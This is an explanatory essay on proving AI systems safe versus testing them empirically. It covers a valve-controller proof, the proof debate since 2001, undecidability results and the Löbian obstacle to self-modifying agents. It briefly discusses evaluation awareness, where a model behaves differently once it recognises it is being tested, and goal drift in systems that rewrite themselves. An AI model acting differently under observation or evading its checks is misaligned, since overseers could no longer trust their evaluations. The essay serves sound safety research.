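# Provably safe AI and empirically tested AI: whether proofs can arrive in time, and which path has the better expected outcome

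## Two ways to judge an AI system safe

AI developers and the governments that oversee them need a way to decide when a system is safe enough to use. The two main methods are formal verification and empirical testing. *Formal verification* means proving that a mathematical model of the system meets a stated specification in every case the model covers. *Empirical testing* means judging the system by its observed behaviour in evaluations, in adversarial trials where people try to make it misbehave, and in ordinary use. Chip makers routinely use both methods.

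For powerful AI, proof and testing have become rival policies. Some researchers want developers to deploy such systems only with a mathematical proof that they are safe and will keep their goals. Others expect such proofs to come too late or cover too little, and would rely on tests. The debate began in the early 2000s and is now mainly about *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at any given time, and their successors. Much of it is about what a proof covers and what it leaves out, which even a very small system can illustrate.

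### A valve, a limit and a proof

A small computer might control the inlet valve of a tank that can safely hold gas at up to 100 bar. Once a second, the controller reads the pressure. If the reading is below 90 bar, it holds the valve open for the next second; otherwise it holds the valve shut.

To prove anything about this controller, an engineer needs three things in mathematical form. The first is a description of the controller, which the rule above already gives. The second is a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings from which one can work out what its actions would cause. Two statements are enough here: an open valve raises the pressure by at most 5 bar per second, and with the valve shut the pressure does not rise. The third is the *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, the specification is p(t) ≤ 100 for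 every t, where p(t) is the pressure after t seconds.

The controller might run for years, so nobody can check the seconds one by one. Instead the engineer looks for an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. "The pressure is at most 100 bar" works here, and the proof goes by induction over steps:

- At the start the tank is empty, so p(0) = 0, which is below 100.
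- Suppose p(t) ≤ 100 and the reading is below 90. The valve opens, and p(t+1) ≤ p(t) + 5 < 95.
- Suppose p(t) ≤ 100 and the reading is 90 or more. The valve stays shut, and p(t+1) ≤ p(t) ≤ 100.

Either way, the condition still holds one second later. Since it holds at second 0, it also holds at second 1, at second 2, and so on without end.

A specification cannot always serve as its own invariant, as it did here. Suppose the valve responds a second late, so that each reading decides its position in the following second. Then "at most 100 bar" is no longer preserved from one second to the next, because a tank at 99 bar with the valve still open satisfies it, and a second later the pressure may be 104. The real system never gets into that state, but to prove this, the engineer needs a stronger invariant, namely that the pressure is at most 100 bar, and below 95 whenever the valve is open. Each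 step preserves this invariant. If the valve is open now, the pressure is below 95 and will stay below 100. If the valve will be open in the next second, the current reading is below 90, so the pressure will then be below 95. Finding such invariants is a large part of the work in real verification projects.

An engineer who wants more assurance than a proof on paper gives can use a *proof checker*, a small program that confirms each step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker accepts every step, the theorem holds, whether a student, a rival company or an AI system wrote the proof.

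The theorem's value depends on the *trusted base*, which is everything the proof assumes. In this case, the sensor must give the true pressure, the valve must close on command, the processor must execute the rule as written, and the checker must be sound. No fire beside the tank may heat the gas while the valve is shut, and the tank must be able to hold 100 bar. If the sensor reads 15 bar too low, the controller will keep opening the valve until the true pressure reaches 105, and the tank may come close to 110. The proof is still valid in that case, but its assumption about the sensor is false.

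Engineers can sometimes weaken a premise, for example by assuming only that the reading is within 5 bar of the true pressure. In the version without the delay, an open valve then implies a true pressure below 95, so the next value stays below 100 and the theorem still holds. With an error of 6 bar, it fails. The proof now allows for a mediocre sensor, but it still depends on someone's assurance that the error is never more than 5 bar.

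### The same controller on a test bench

A tester could ignore the equations, connect the controller to a real tank, and run it many times from different starting pressures and with gas drawn off at different rates. She would also try to make it fail, for instance by pulling out the sensor cable or cutting the power halfway through a step.

Suppose she completes 3,000 independent runs and the pressure never passes 100 bar. If each run has probability f of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f) to the power 3,000, which drops to 5 percent when f is about one in a thousand. She can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one run in a thousand would fail. In general, n runs without a failure support an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so to claim a failure rate below one in a million she needs about three million such runs. The bound holds only if the runs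 are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will use the tank.

The two claims differ in logical form. The proof establishes that the pressure stays within the limit in *every* sequence of events in a model of the equipment, however rare or strange. Testing shows that the real equipment stayed within the limit on certain runs, from which the tester infers how often it would do so on others.

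Each method can therefore miss faults that the other finds easily. If the controller's software keeps time with a 32-bit counter of milliseconds, the counter overflows after 49.7 days, so a week of bench testing won't show what happens then. A proof will, provided the engineer modelled the counter as finite. A tester with a second gauge would discover in an afternoon that the sensor reads 15 bar low, but a proof that assumes a true reading can't detect the error.

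Both methods get harder when the system has to interpret images or text. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values, so any set of test images covers only a tiny fraction of them. A proof could in principle cover them all, but someone would first have to define mathematically what counts as a pedestrian, for example. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), written by participants in a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, reaches much the same conclusion. It says that testing gives no formal guarantees and often lacks good measures of coverage, while formal verification gives guarantees but scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning.

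### Why neither method is simply certain or uncertain

Proofs, like tests, can leave doubt about whether a system is safe. Cryptographers have pursued "provable security" for decades, and *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) collects several cases in which proofs fell short. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that had led the early call for proofs about AI. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme would require an attacker to factor a very large number, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest then pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing would have a much easier time, a case that Rabin's formal definition of security had left out. Other attackers have bypassed the mathematics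 by measuring the power that a computer draws while it encrypts. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof that contained an error, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the scheme.

A proof checker would have caught the mistake in the signature scheme, but it would not have helped Rabin, whose deduction was sound. Rabin's kind of failure is more worrying for AI, because machines can take over the checking of deductions while people still have to choose the specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 scientists and officials, separates the two tasks using an old engineering distinction. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that it is the right system to build,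 which no theorem about the specification can establish.

A single test can prove a system unsafe. If one run ends at 104 bar, the controller is unsafe, and no world model is needed to show it. Inferring that a system is safe from tests it has passed is harder, especially with advanced AI. Unlike a valve, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and this can change how it behaves. The tests then no longer resemble use, so running more of them will not help.

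An engineer can combine both kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case for the tank might contain the induction proof, the sensor's calibration records and the bench test results. People disagree about whether a safety case for an AI system can be good enough if it contains no proofs, or proofs of only minor parts.

### How developers make a frontier model and decide to release it

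Unlike the valve controller, a frontier model has no rule that someone wrote and anyone can read. Developers begin with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. In the first stage of training, the network receives stretches of text and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the fragment that came next and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that fragment more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The developers then train the model on examples of good answers. After that, people or other models score its outputs, or a program checks whether its code runs, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

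The code that runs the finished model is short and describes the arithmetic. The parameters hold what is particular to the model. Developers write documents describing the character they want and place instructions ahead of a user's conversation, but the network processes all of this as text. No part of the program executes it the way the tank controller executes "below 90, open". Good training scores don't establish the model's goal either, since different internal goals could produce the same scored answers. Anyone who hopes to prove that a model has a certain goal and will keep it therefore lacks what the tank engineer started with, an explicit rule that the program executes.

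Release decisions in 2026 therefore rest on tests. Song and colleagues write that regulations and the commitments of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require developers to assess risks, and that developers decide whether to deploy based on the assessment. The decision depends on *risk thresholds*, which are levels of measured risk or capability at which the developer must take a specific action. For example, a model might cross a threshold if tests found that it could give substantial help to people planning cyberattacks. Before release, the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, tests the model for dangerous abilities, tries to get around its safeguards, and watches how it acts when it works on its own. The developer compares the results with its thresholds, then releases the model, adds safeguards, limits access or holds the model back. It reports the tests and its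 reasoning in a *system card* published with the model. Usually the same company trains the model, sets the thresholds and judges the results.

This procedure does not require a proof. Song and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses: research benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world, and evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment's design.

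### The dispute from 2001 to 2023

The demand for proof came from people who expected AI to look far more like the valve controller than it does today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's declared mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out the early programme. He used "Friendly", with a capital letter, to describe an AI whose makers had deliberately given it benevolent motives.

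Self-improvement is what made proof seem necessary. In his chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared an AI that rewrites its own code to a chip with 155 million transistors that nobody can repair after sale. Chip engineers cope by choosing the intermediate steps of a proof themselves, letting a complex program fill in the details and a simple one check them. An AI might do the same for each change to itself, he suggested, and so achieve *goal stability*, which means keeping the same goals while it learns, modifies itself or builds a successor. The attraction lies in how errors add up. If each rewrite carries an independent 0.1 percent chance of corrupting the goals, a system that rewrites itself a thousand times has only about a 37 percent chance of arriving with its goals intact. Steps in a formal proof do not decay like this. As Yudkowsky put it in a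 mailing-list comment of 2005, which MIRI later reprinted, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, so long as the axioms are consistent. (Whether a system can give such a proof about a successor that reasons by its own rules is another matter; logicians know the difficulty as the Löbian obstacle.)

MIRI found few places where he had written of "provably" Friendly AI, and thought he probably meant proofs about the system's internal structure, to raise confidence in it, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world.

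Critics still attacked the plan. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called OpenCog and had held the title of research director at the Singularity Institute, wrote a long rebuttal in 2010 that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried on its site. He disputed what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He doubted that such a design was feasible. He argued that proofs apply to mathematical computers, while real ones obey a physics that scientists keep revising, and that nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "friendliness" into a precise goal. He also suspected that any intelligence running on realistic hardware would be fundamentally unpredictable. His own theoretical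 design that came nearest to provable safety needed far too much computing power to build.

The point about physics is weak, since it would apply equally to every bridge. The other two have held up better. Instead of relying on proof, Goertzel wanted researchers to build early, limited systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, form a theory, and only then decide together whether to go further or pause. This plan is an early form of today's testing regime. It assumes, as he openly said, that progress towards superhuman AI would be gradual enough for the early systems to be safe to study. He also thought that refusing to build AGI would lead to deaths, because advanced AI could help cure disease.

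Two years later, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. One of his objections, which a user of the forum LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, was about proof. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most capable people had checked it, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent. The formula might fail to express the intended values, those values might turn out to be catastrophic, or the AI's picture of the world might be flawed in a way that emerged only once it had begun to change things. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would bet the world on an untested theory. He admitted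 that he had no tight argument for the 90 percent, which is best read as a measure of his distrust.

He preferred "tool" AI, which would offer plans for people to consider and would not act by itself. Yudkowsky answered only that part of the critique. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he argued that specifying a machine that only gives advice would raise most of the same mathematical problems. Others addressed the value of proof. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala warned that a Friendliness proof might be wrong, and that any AGI people could actually build would differ greatly from the idealised mathematics behind it. András Kornai defended the demand for proof. His paper, as summarised on LessWrong in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, argues that ordinary safety engineering can determine how much risk from AGI is tolerable, and that this level is so low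 that only mathematical proof can ensure it isn't exceeded.

The limits of testing partly support Kornai. If failure would kill everyone, even one chance in a million is a large risk, and nobody can run the three million trials of a superintelligence needed to test for a risk that small. But Karnofsky's worry applies to proofs too. If there is one chance in ten that the specification is wrong, a flawless proof that the system meets it does not bring the total risk down to one in a million. MIRI conceded in 2013 that no system can be provably friendly in the strongest sense. It defended proofs as a source of extra confidence alongside testing, and did not expect anyone to verify an entire AGI, since perhaps only the top layer of control would be simple enough.

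In 2012 a neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the following decade learned networks displaced hand-designed programs in most of AI. Yudkowsky's 2008 plan had relied on programmers with "strong insight into intelligence" who would build a mind deliberately, with exact control over how it changed. Deep learning produced capable systems without that insight. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), from Self-Aware Systems, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro still called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. But very little could be proved about the leading systems of the next ten years.

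Omohundro returned to the subject with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark in *Provably safe systems* (2023), a self-described manifesto against treating AI as an inscrutable black box. They put some of their hope in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's parameters what it is computing. Once researchers understand the computation, they might distil it into a form they can reason about mathematically. The paper also argues that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so designers can build safety into the machines, networks and institutions around the AGI as well as into the AGI itself. That November, Dalrymple (2023) made a related case in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for ARIA, a British government research agency, suggesting that a combination of scientific world models and mathematical proofs "may be the answer". Proposals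 that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to give quantitative safety guarantees are now called Guaranteed Safe AI.

### The two questions

The revived proposals require less than the programme of the 2000s did, because a proof about what an AI system's actions can do doesn't have to start from an understanding of how the system thinks. But researchers also have less time. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were arguing about machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas companies now release more capable models every few months on the basis of tests. The first question is therefore whether researchers can produce proofs that cover the dangers that matter before developers deploy systems capable of causing them.

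The second question is whether it is better to wait for proofs. Waiting has a *delay cost*, the value that people lose, or the other risks they run, while they hold back a beneficial technology. Going ahead on tests alone risks an irreversible failure that the tests did not catch. An answer to the first question does not settle the second, because someone may be willing to wait fifty years for proofs if the alternative looks bad enough, or may think that even five years is too long.

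## Mathematical results on proving safety and stable goals

People on both sides of the debate tend to claim more than the theorems they cite support, usually because they read words such as "every" and "decide" too carelessly. Some who doubt that proofs can work cite Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel, who showed in the 1930s that there are questions no algorithm can settle and truths that cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. Some who want proofs cite an earlier theorem of Gödel's, which seems to imply that every safe system has a proof of its safety.

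### Rice's theorem and programs written with their proofs

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write another program, D, that runs H to check whether D will halt, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "never halts". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

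Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953 to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof shows that a general safety checker could solve Turing's halting problem. In this example, a valve controller is safe if it never outputs "open" when the pressure reading is 90 bar or more. Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. For any program X and input w, we can write a program N that first runs X on w without outputting anything and, if that run finishes, outputs "open" whatever the reading. N is unsafe if X halts on w, and safe otherwise, because it then never outputs a command. The checker's verdict on N would therefore reveal whether X halts on w, which Turing showed that no algorithm can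 decide in general.

The theorem covers only a program's behaviour, not properties of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can easily decide. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but 1,000 bits of memory already allow 2 to the power 1,000 states.

The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that a developer needs a proof about one program, not a checker that works for every program. No algorithm can decide for every possible loop whether it ends, but a programmer who writes a loop that counts from 1 to 10 knows that it does. Likewise, the engineer with the gas tank chose a rule simple enough to reason about. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee turned this idea into a technique called *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof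 of its safety and the recipient checks the proof by machine before running the program. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always finishes. If the supplier cannot find a proof, the recipient refuses the program, even though it may be harmless. Many compilers similarly reject some programs that would have run without error, because they cannot establish that in advance.

The reply is sound, and Rice's theorem does not rule out a policy of requiring proofs. It does rule out a different plan, in which developers build any system they like and then submit it to a universal verifier. That plan is uncomfortably close to how developers make frontier models. Even so, the theorem does not apply directly to a trained network. A network that reads a limited amount of text and outputs one fragment of a word performs a finite calculation. A computer could in principle decide the properties of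 that calculation, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The theorem applies in full to programs that a model might write and run with as much memory as they need, but a designer could require a proof for each of those programs too.

### The claim that no verifier can exist

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest recent claim of impossibility. It argues that no procedure for certifying the safety of a sufficiently expressive AGI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible procedure never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time.

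Gumbau Mezquita's verifier has to handle an arbitrary program, so his result for unlimited machines is Rice's theorem. He answers the objection that real machines are finite with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic, the language of "for all" and "there exists", that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can guarantee safety across all finite hardware configurations. He concedes that a computer can decide whether a program is safe on any one fixed configuration by exhaustive search, though in the worst case this would take an absurd amount of computation. His example is chess, which has a finite tree of about 10^44 positions, too many for anyone ever to search completely.

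Undecidability means that no single method can answer all the questions in an infinite family. It does not make any particular question in the family unanswerable, even one that covers infinitely many cases. The proof about the tank, for example, covers every second, without end. An engineer could likewise prove by induction that a routine for protecting memory works for every size of memory, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

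The result depends just as much on completeness. A verifier that rejects everything it cannot certify can be both infallible and fast, and a rule against deployment without proof requires nothing more. Gumbau Mezquita includes proof-carrying code in his list of ways to contain an AGI and correctly notes that it bars the system from safe actions whose proofs are too complex. His theorems do not indicate how many safe actions this would rule out. Few people would mind if verifiers rejected one useful action in a thousand, but if they rejected nearly all of them, the policy would amount to a ban.

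He then considers systems that rewrite themselves, representing rewriting by a rule, Φ, that turns any program x into a successor Φ(x). He asks whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe. Under certain conditions, including that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide this for every x. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of having a successor with the same safety status. For that to be a property of behaviour, any two programs that behave identically must have successors that behave identically. This is a strong condition, since two such programs may contain different code for rewriting themselves.

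He wrongly infers from this that even when people know a system is safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. His own example is a counterexample. There, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ replaces it with a program that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "it will become unsafe" is right about all of them.

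For some other rules the question is undecidable. Suppose that "safe" means giving an output on input 0, and that each new program does on 0 what the old one did on 1. Predicting whether a safe program stays safe is then equivalent to the halting problem. But designers can choose a rule that has the system search for a limited time for a proof that a proposed successor is safe, and leave itself unchanged if it finds none. As long as everything the system proves is true, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita concedes something similar, writing that restricting Φ to a small set of permitted changes escapes the theorem but gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

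Another of his theorems is a better argument against testing than against proof. It concerns a verifier that checks only a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and approves the system whenever all of that behaviour is correct. For any such verifier there is a sequence of systems, each replacing the last, that all pass, although each fails on some untested input. If the tests at stage t cover the inputs from 0 to t, for instance, the system at that stage can pass them all and fail on t + 1. He accepts that this is unlikely to happen by accident. He also claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time must miss some failures in this way, which is wrong, because a verifier can read the program's code. His argument that any adequate supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI, and so need its own supervisor, has the same gap, because a small proof checker can check the work of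 a far more capable prover.

### A system that people trust and a problem it cannot solve

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a conclusion that sounds similar, by a different route. Their theorem is that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI. Its meaning depends on three definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer.
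- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance of finding a solution too.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A takes any program and always outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". A program G runs A on G itself, then loops forever if A outputs "halts" and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it can never output "halts" here, because that would make the claim false. It must give another output, so G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore give a short proof that G halts, but A can never report this, so A is not an AGI by the third definition.

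The result depends mostly on the definition of AGI, which rules out a system for a single failure, even on a problem constructed around the system's own output. People fail similar tests. Suppose Ada is a mathematician who asserts only truths. She cannot assert the sentence "Ada will never assert this sentence" without making it false, so it is true. All her colleagues can say so, but few people would think Ada less intelligent because she can't.

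Panigrahy and Sharan note that their definitions are strict, that looser ones may be enough in practice, and that a system subject to the theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining A to handle G does not remove the limit, since the new system has a new G. They also prove a version of the theorem with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but a safe, trusted system must answer "don't know" about it unless the system runs for nearly T steps. Another version relaxes safety, so that a system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system always answers "don't know".

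In this paper, "safe" means truthful. A system could meet that definition and still do great harm, while one that sometimes made a false claim about an odd program might do none. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether researchers can prove that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. It does show an asymmetry between A and outsiders, who can assume that A is safe and draw conclusions from that. If A reasoned the same way, it would wrongly report that G halts.

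### Whether every safe system has a proof

Steve Omohundro, co-author of the 2023 manifesto for provably safe systems, has argued that if a system is safe, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a proof of its safety exists.

Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in 1929, guarantees that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A model is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. The usual axioms for the whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, have the familiar numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as one model, but they also have "nonstandard" models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. A program might be safe at every ordinary second and yet violate its specification at one of the extra "seconds" in a nonstandard model. The statement that it is always safe would then be true of the real program but false in that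 model, so the completeness theorem would not supply a proof.

One such program is a controller that keeps the valve shut while it checks every possible proof in Peano arithmetic, one by one, and opens the valve only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the valve will stay shut forever. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 rules out. Standard set theory is stronger and does prove it, but if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove the same about a controller that searches for a contradiction in set theory.

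No fixed list of true axioms is enough to prove every safe program safe. If one were, we could test any program by running it on one computer and watching for a violation, while a second computer searched through all possible proofs from the axioms. The first would eventually reach a violation if the program were unsafe, and the second would eventually find a proof if it were safe. This method would decide safety for every program, which is impossible.

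Omohundro's claim is therefore false in general, but the counterexamples are programs that hardly anyone would want to deploy. When people design a program to be safe, there is usually a reason why it is safe, and stating that reason carefully gives a proof. Omohundro himself recommends designing systems with verification in mind. The claim is also correct for a finite model of a system over a fixed period, such as the next billion seconds. A computer could in principle check every case the model allows, and the record of that calculation would be a proof, though it might be far too long for anyone to produce.

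The completeness theorem can also help an engineer find missing assumptions. Suppose the tank is safe only because no fire will start beside it, but the axioms do not mention fires. Then there is a model that satisfies all the axioms and in which the tank bursts. If the engineer cannot find a proof that the tank is safe, she can look for such a model to see what the axioms leave out.

### How small errors add up over many rewrites

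All these results are about what a system does. The early advocates of proof also wanted a guarantee that its goals would last, mainly because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite carries an independent 0.1 percent risk of losing the goals, they have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

For a system's goals to have a 99 percent chance of surviving 1,000 changes, the risk per change must be no more than about one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, for each change, to support that figure. For a billion changes, the risk per change must be no more than about one in 100 billion. But over ten changes, a risk of 0.1 percent each leaves the goals intact 99 percent of the time. The case for proof therefore depends heavily on how often a system rewrites itself.

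The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If each version is more careful than the last, so that the risk starts at 0.1 percent and halves with every change, the total risk stays below 0.2 percent however many changes follow. In general, the chance of survival stays above zero if the risks of the changes add up to a finite sum. The calculation further assumes that nobody notices and repairs a corrupted goal, which is reasonable for a system beyond human control but not for today's models.

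The strongest argument for proof is that its risks are shared across steps rather than independent. A wrong axiom or a faulty checker would affect every step in the same way, so a system that relies on proofs runs that risk once instead of a thousand times. The remaining risk may still be large, because if the specification describes the wrong goal, correct proofs will preserve that goal through every step.

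### The Löbian obstacle

For this plan to work, a system must be able to prove that its successor is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, which approve similar agents in turn, like identical tiles spreading across a floor. They found that the obvious way to have an agent prove its successor safe conflicts with a theorem of logic.

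Suppose the parent agent reasons in a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and has a goal G, such as that the tank never bursts. It takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule.

The successor is meant to be more intelligent than the parent, so the parent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would already be as intelligent. MIRI's researchers call this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The parent has to reason from the successor's rule instead. Here □φ means "T proves φ", and b is any action the successor might take.

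1. By its rule, the successor does b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. The parent can establish this by examining the successor's code. So if the successor does b, then □(b leads to G).
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs to prove something stronger: if the successor does b, then b really does lead to G.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, T must prove that □(b leads to G) implies that b leads to G. In other words, T must prove that its own proofs on this subject can be relied on.
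4. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "□φ implies φ" only if T already proves φ.
5. The parent can therefore take the step only for actions that T can prove good directly. It would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, and by the Vingean principle it cannot do that for a more intelligent successor.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "□φ implies φ", and add "not φ" to T. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

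The successor has the right goal and meets the parent's own standard of evidence, yet the parent still cannot approve it. MIRI's researchers named this problem the *Löbian obstacle*. The successor meets the standard of evidence, so the problem differs from the one proof-carrying code has with safe programs that lack proofs. The designers cannot solve it by giving T an extra axiom stating that whatever the enlarged theory proves is true. The enlarged theory would then prove "if this theory proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. The obstacle also remains for reasoners with limited memory and processing time, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them.

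Human designers who believe T's theorems are true can approve the successor without difficulty, just as outsiders can see that Panigrahy and Sharan's program G halts. The obstacle arises when a system has to approve its successors by itself.

### Partial remedies

A designer could build in a permanent checker that requires a proof in T for every action, whichever version of the system proposes it. No version then needs to trust the next, because the checker examines each action separately. However, the system must never improve its checker or its axioms, or build anything whose actions bypass the checker.

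The parent could instead use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 add the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T5 can trust a successor that reasons in T4. The fifth successor reasons in T0 and cannot approve another. Starting with a stronger theory allows more generations, but each successor still reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

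In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed this line of work under the name *Vingean reflection*, meaning reliable reasoning about successors more intelligent than oneself. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They used proof because it was the best formal model they had of reasoning about a successor in general terms, and they hoped that lessons from it would carry over to more realistic agents.

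In the same year, Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented part of the theory in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Their tool used a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". To get round Löb's theorem, they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that standard set theory cannot prove it exists. With an endless hierarchy of such sets, they could extend the method towards systems that replace their own code. The assumption serves the same purpose as a higher theory in the chain, and engineers who used the method would have to accept axioms stronger than those of ordinary mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool for proofs about such systems, but not an agent that improves itself.

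The approach that moved furthest from proof was *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities act like prices in a betting market, and the defining condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. One consequence is that the algorithm comes to treat its own future probabilities as reliable, which Löb's theorem does not prevent because it does not treat them as certain. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on the algorithm's error at any given time, and the algorithm needs far too much computation for practical use. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so a further theory would have to connect it to goals and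 actions.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on the same hint, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A property *tiles* if an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves to keep it.

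Ordinary decision theories can fail this test, as a thought experiment about a coin shows. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain 45 dollars on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent following *updateless decision theory* avoids this problem by choosing what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

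Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its success. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. For example, instead of altering its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as if it had. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that includes self-modification.

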